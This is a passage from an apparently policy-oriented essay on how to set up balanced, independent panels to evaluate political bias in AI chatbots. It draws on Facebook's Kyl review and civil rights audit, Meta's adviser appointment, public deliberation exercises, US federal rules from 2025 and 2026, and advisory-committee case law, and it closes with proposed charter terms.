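3. **Choice of prompts:** Draw lots. If the sides disagree about 40 prompts, a random draw of 20 is unlikely to favour either side much. Lots are a poor way to settle one decisive question, as in Virginia, and people in the experiment on content juries gave a coin flip one of the lowest scores for legitimacy.
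4. **Absences:** Require both sides to be present, but name two substitutes for each side in advance so that nobody can stop the work by leaving.
5. **Reopened ratings:** Set a deadline for challenges before anyone sees the totals. If someone later finds a real error, such as a missing paragraph in an answer, check every answer for the same error and not just the one that would change the ranking.

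### Observer rules

Watching people rate answers online would reveal little, because the judgment takes place in their heads. Observers can do more good by watching the steps around the rating. Each side should have the same number of observers, and they should be able to:

- see how the evaluator chose the prompts and which ones it dropped;
- see which raters the evaluator excluded, with the number from each side;
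- run the scoring code on the original ratings;
- file written objections, which the evaluator publishes with its replies.

Observers should not contact raters or change ratings. They should also keep the prompts secret until the evaluator has collected all the answers.

The Bipartisan Policy Center warns that live-streaming an audit can spread misinformation if viewers don't understand what they see. Similarly, an observer of an AI evaluation who sees the evaluator remove 60 conservative raters might suspect fraud, even if all 60 had failed a check for automated responses. The evaluator should therefore explain each step in writing beforehand.

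## Decide who appoints and pays the evaluators

Whoever picks a panel's members can control its verdict even when both sides have equal numbers. Suppose an AI company needs five conservatives for a panel of ten and has 100 to choose from, of whom 70 think its chatbot is biased and 30 think it is fair. A random draw of five would include none of the 70 only about once in 500 tries, but the company could pick all five from the 30 and still truthfully report that half the panel was conservative.

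The company can also steer the panel by setting its questions, budget and timetable. It might ask only about paired essays, on which most models in Anthropic's test scored about 95 percent. It might pay for 30 prompts, enough to detect only a very large lean, or delay an unwelcome report until a newer model has replaced the one tested. A campaign group that pays for an evaluation because it expects to find bias can steer a panel in the same ways.

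### Kyl's review of conservatives' complaints

In 2018 Facebook hired two outsiders to look into complaints from opposite political sides. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, heard from conservatives, while Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, led an audit of the company's civil rights record. Neither project concerned chatbots, but an AI company with critics on both sides could easily do the same.

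Kyl's task was to review concerns about "perceived bias" against conservatives. A team from the law firm Covington & Burling interviewed about 133 organisations, individuals and lawmakers (Kyl, 2019, *Covington Interim Report*). The team defined "conservative" broadly enough to include libertarians, religious traditionalists and free speech advocates. It gave more weight to complaints that came with documented examples or matched other people's accounts. Facebook let the team choose the interviewees and reach its own conclusions.

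The complaints fell into six groups: how Facebook ranked posts, its content rules, how it enforced them, its advertising rules, how it enforced those, and the shortage of conservatives among its staff and directors. Some interviewees said Facebook had wrongly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. Others distrusted the company's fact-checkers or objected to its having any policy on "hate speech".

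Facebook made several changes during the review. It had been rejecting anti-abortion advertisements that showed premature babies with medical tubes, and it narrowed that ban to images of visible pain, distress, blood or bruising. It also let users appeal against most removals, hired staff to work with right-of-centre groups, and promised a range of viewpoints on its planned Oversight Board, which would review difficult content decisions.

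The interviews could show what conservatives believed but not whether Facebook treated their posts worse than other people's. Next TV's *Independent Facebook 'Bias' Audit Concludes There's Still Work to be Done* makes this point, as did critics in both camps. The Republican senator Josh Hawley called the review "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" and wanted a trusted third party to examine Facebook's algorithm and key documents (Hawley (2019), in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit*). On the other side, the campaign group MediaJustice said the report provided no evidence of actual bias.

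Choosing a prominent Republican therefore did little to satisfy Republicans who wanted evidence. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the changes fell far short of what conservatives had hoped. Kyl also presented preliminary findings to Facebook in August 2018, a year before the public report came out, which gave the company plenty of time to prepare its response.

### Murphy's civil rights audit

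Murphy's audit had a wider mandate. According to its final report (Facebook, 2020), civil rights groups and some members of Congress had urged the company to undertake the audit, which was meant to help it identify and prioritise problems. Murphy worked with Megan Cacace, a partner at a civil rights law firm, and consulted dozens of civil rights organisations. Over two years they examined Facebook's policies and practices on elections, the census, content moderation, hiring, advertising, algorithmic bias and privacy, and published three reports.

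In the last of these, the auditors found "serious setbacks" that had marred Facebook's progress (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). They criticised the company for leaving up several controversial posts by President Trump and thought it "far too reluctant" to adopt strong rules against misinformation and voter suppression.

Facebook also made changes during this audit. In 2019 it banned praise of white nationalism and, under a separate legal settlement, stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode. In 2020 it promised to appoint a senior executive for civil rights. In a post titled *Making Progress on Civil Rights*, its chief operating officer said the audit had had a profound effect on the company (Sandberg, 2020).

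Many civil rights advocates were still "disheartened, frustrated, and angry" after years of asking Facebook to do more, according to the audit report, as quoted in *5 key things Facebook must improve, according to civil rights audit* (Abril, 2020). The liberal watchdog Media Matters (2020) presented the findings as proof that the company had neglected civil rights while catering to right-wing media. Conservatives also had reason to dislike the audit, because many of Kyl's interviewees feared stronger rules on speech.

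Murphy's audit was the more useful of the two because Murphy assessed what Facebook did and published findings that embarrassed the company paying for the audit. But Facebook still decided which recommendations to accept.

### What one balanced audit could have done

The two reviews gave Facebook conflicting advice, and neither had to resolve the conflict. The Kyl review relayed requests for fewer restrictions on speech, while the civil rights audit called for more. Facebook could grant the easiest requests from each and tell both groups that it had listened. MediaJustice and its allies objected to Facebook running the Kyl review at the same time as the audit.

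A joint audit could have tested the central dispute on one set of posts. The auditors would have drawn a random sample, hidden the posters' names, and had reviewers from both sides decide whether each post broke Facebook's written rules. The sample would have included posts by people who had never complained, whom Kyl's method was likely to miss.

The two sides would also have had to agree on how to measure unfairness. In this invented example, Facebook removes every post that breaks its rules, along with some that don't:

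| | Conservative posts | Liberal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts removed | 600 | 300 |
| Posts removed by mistake | 60 | 30 |
| Mistakes as a share of removals | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Mistakes as a share of posts that obeyed the rules | 0.63 percent | 0.31 percent |

Facebook could correctly say that it was equally accurate for liberals and conservatives, since one in ten removals was a mistake for each group. A conservative could also correctly reply that a harmless conservative post was twice as likely to be removed as a harmless liberal one. Separate auditors could each choose the figure that suited them, whereas joint auditors would have to publish both or explain why one mattered more.

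A joint audit by a balanced panel made sense for the area where the two sets of complaints overlapped, mainly the rules on speech and their enforcement. It would not have suited everything in Murphy's mandate. Whether an advertising tool lets landlords discriminate illegally, for example, is a legal question, and civil rights groups could fairly refuse to bargain over it with political opponents.

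### Meta's appointment of Robby Starbuck

In August 2025, Meta appointed Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, as an adviser on AI bias, so the adviser came from one political side. Starbuck had sued the company in April because its chatbot, Meta AI, generated the false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Under the settlement, he became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team to help reduce political bias and invented information in the company's AI models, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

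Meta gave its reasons in a joint statement, quoted by KION, from Starbuck and Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer. They said Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since engaging with Starbuck, and that he and the company would continue this work together.

Many LGBTQ+ advocacy groups criticised the appointment. Starbuck was known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, and companies had cut back several of these programmes under pressure. Attitude, a British LGBTQ+ magazine, reports that Meta did not disclose whether it had also paid Starbuck compensation.

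Starbuck had a strong complaint about accuracy because the chatbot had made a damaging false claim about him. That experience does not qualify anyone to decide what counts as a neutral answer on transgender rights, for example. An activist can still be good at spotting errors that favour opponents, but the announcement named no counterpart to spot errors that favour the activist's own side. Meta also claimed "tremendous strides" without providing a test that outsiders could check.

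### Stakeholder panels and public assemblies

A stakeholder panel for a chatbot used in schools might include teachers, parents, pupils and disability groups, but the organiser decides which interests are represented. A public assembly leaves the organiser less discretion because it recruits ordinary people, often to match the makeup of the population.

AI companies have tried several versions of this second approach. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched US adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on party. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules but had a similar political lean. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on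 disability rights, to Claude's rules.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. In 2025 it had about 1,000 people from different countries compare possible answers to sensitive prompts. It then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected others.

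In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed chatbots in small groups, and answered the same questions before and after.

No company had to follow the results of these exercises. Each company also chose the subject, so participants could say how a chatbot should treat a sensitive question but not whether, for example, the company should delay its next model. The companies asked participants what the rules should be, and a separate evaluation would still have to test whether the models followed them.

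The Oversight Board that Facebook promised during Kyl's review has more power. Meta must follow its decisions to restore or remove particular posts, but not its advice on general policy. Facebook initially put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that the company could not cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. But Facebook also chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. An AI company could pay its evaluators through a similar trust and let others appoint them.

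### What the US government requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order issued in July 2025, sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Sellers can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or their own evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the seller broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the seller must pay for removing the model.

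The White House budget office explained how to apply the order in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often includes test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

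Agencies may also ask for the seller's bias tests and methods, such as tests using paired political prompts, but they don't have to. A seller could therefore meet the minimum without a dedicated test of political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing sellers to evaluate themselves. Relying on users' reports also has a weakness seen on Birdwatch, where people mostly challenged the other political side.

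In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would reach well beyond government contracts. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. As the law firm Steptoe explains, consumers expect accurate answers, so a company that deliberately steers its model towards a goal other than accuracy without telling them may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception. A company could protect itself with a clear and prominent notice, but a general disclaimer would probably not be enough.

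The proposal also covers steering that state law requires. The FTC says Colorado's AI law, for example, pushes companies to alter accurate answers, and it suggests that federal law may override such rules. Courts have not yet decided whether the FTC is right.

| Document | Evidence it asks for | Who judges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Disclosure of instructions, specifications, evaluations or similar documents | The agency buying the model | In force |
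| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The four items above, with bias tests optional | The agency buying the model | Expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Signs of deliberate steering that the company did not disclose | The FTC when it brings a case, and then the courts | Proposed; comments closed on July 31, 2026 |

The Federal Register still listed the FTC's statement as a proposal at the end of August. None of the three documents calls for a balanced panel or an independent evaluator.

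A balanced panel's verdict would also be weak evidence of a violation, because both the neutrality principle and the FTC's proposal depend on what the developer intended. Suppose Republicans and Democrats agree that a chatbot leans left on immigration. The lean might come from a deliberate instruction or from the text on which the model trained, and investigators would need internal documents to tell which. A panel could help more before an agency signs a contract, by showing the agency how the model's answers strike people on both sides.

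Critics object to the government taking on this role at all. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reports that other opponents call the FTC's proposal unconstitutional regulation of speech. The objection is stronger against the FTC than against the executive order, since a government that buys a chatbot needs some basis for choosing one.

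The FTC's structure does little to reassure people who distrust the current administration. By law, no party may hold more than three of its five seats, but only two commissioners voted on the proposal, both in favour (FTC, 2026).

### The "fairly balanced" rule for federal committees

When the US government sets up a committee to advise it, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints represented and the work the committee has to do. Agencies must also write a plan for achieving this balance (complaint by the Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). The Act would probably cover a panel that an agency created to advise it on chatbots' neutrality, but not one that an AI company set up for itself.

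The law does not define "fairly", and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), a federal appeals court ruled that judges could not review the balance of certain trade committees because the law gave them no usable standard.

In three rulings from 2026, judges were willing to examine committees but reached different results. In January a judge found that the Energy Department had broken the law in creating its Climate Working Group, five scientists whom the energy secretary had hand-picked. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that the environmental groups that sued had complained about secrecy and lack of balance.

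The second case concerned the committee that recommends vaccines. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and began appointing new ones. In March 2026 a federal judge named Murphy (not the Murphy who audited Facebook) issued a preliminary ruling that this had probably broken the law. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, faulted the government for skipping the rigorous screening it had used for decades.

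In July a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Muslim, Hindu and interfaith groups, who had challenged President Trump's Religious Liberty Commission because all its members came from Christian or Jewish traditions. He said the commission had to be "fairly" balanced, "not perfectly balanced", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses challenge to Trump’s religious liberty panel that it excluded faiths* (2026). He noted the wide range of views within Christianity and Judaism and asked whether the president would otherwise need a quota for every denomination. The groups said their lawsuit had at least forced the administration to release information.

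These few cases suggest that a clear procedure is easier to enforce than a general promise of balance. A judge can check whether officials met in secret or skipped their usual screening, but has no obvious way to decide how many faiths a commission needs. A panel's founding document should therefore specify exact numbers and steps, so that outsiders can tell when someone hasn't followed them.

### Terms for a panel's charter

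A charter is the written agreement between the panel and whoever pays for it. Both should sign and publish it before the panel sees any of the model's answers. The charter can use different numbers from those suggested below, but it should not leave any of them out.

1. **Appointment.** The company should not choose the experts. Organisations on each side nominate 12 people, the other side strikes out three of them, and a public draw picks five of the remaining nine. The charter names the nominating organisations and explains their selection. An independent survey company recruits any lay raters at random.

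2. **Removal.** Nobody can dismiss a member except for a breach listed in the charter, such as leaking prompts. The side that nominated the member fills the vacancy by the original method, which prevents a repeat of the vaccine committee's wholesale replacement.

3. **Questions.** Each side writes half of the prompts. The company may point out an unclear question but can't remove one.

4. **Funding.** The company pays the whole budget into an account run by a third party before work begins. The budget must cover enough ratings to detect a difference that both sides consider important. Members receive the same fee whatever they find, disclose it, and take no other work from the company for two years.

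5. **Access.** The panel tests the same version of the model that the public uses, and learns of any change during the test. It can read the system prompt and the company's earlier bias tests. If it needs real conversations, the company removes personal details under the supervision of someone from each side.

6. **Dissent.** Any two members can add a statement of up to 1,000 words to the report. The panel can't edit it, and the summary has to mention it. The charter also includes the panel's rules for ties.

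7. **Publication.** The report appears on a fixed date, no more than 60 days after testing ends. The company sees it 14 days earlier and can point out factual errors or security risks, but it can't delay the report or change its conclusions. Its reply appears alongside.

8. **Response.** Within 90 days the company says publicly which recommendations it accepts, gives reasons for rejecting any others, and sets a date for each change.

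Companies may resist these terms, especially the seventh, because accepting them means giving up control over bad news. A panel can do much of its work without a company's permission by buying ordinary access to the model, as newspapers and university researchers have done. It would not see the system prompt, internal tests or real conversations, but it could choose its own members, questions and publication date.
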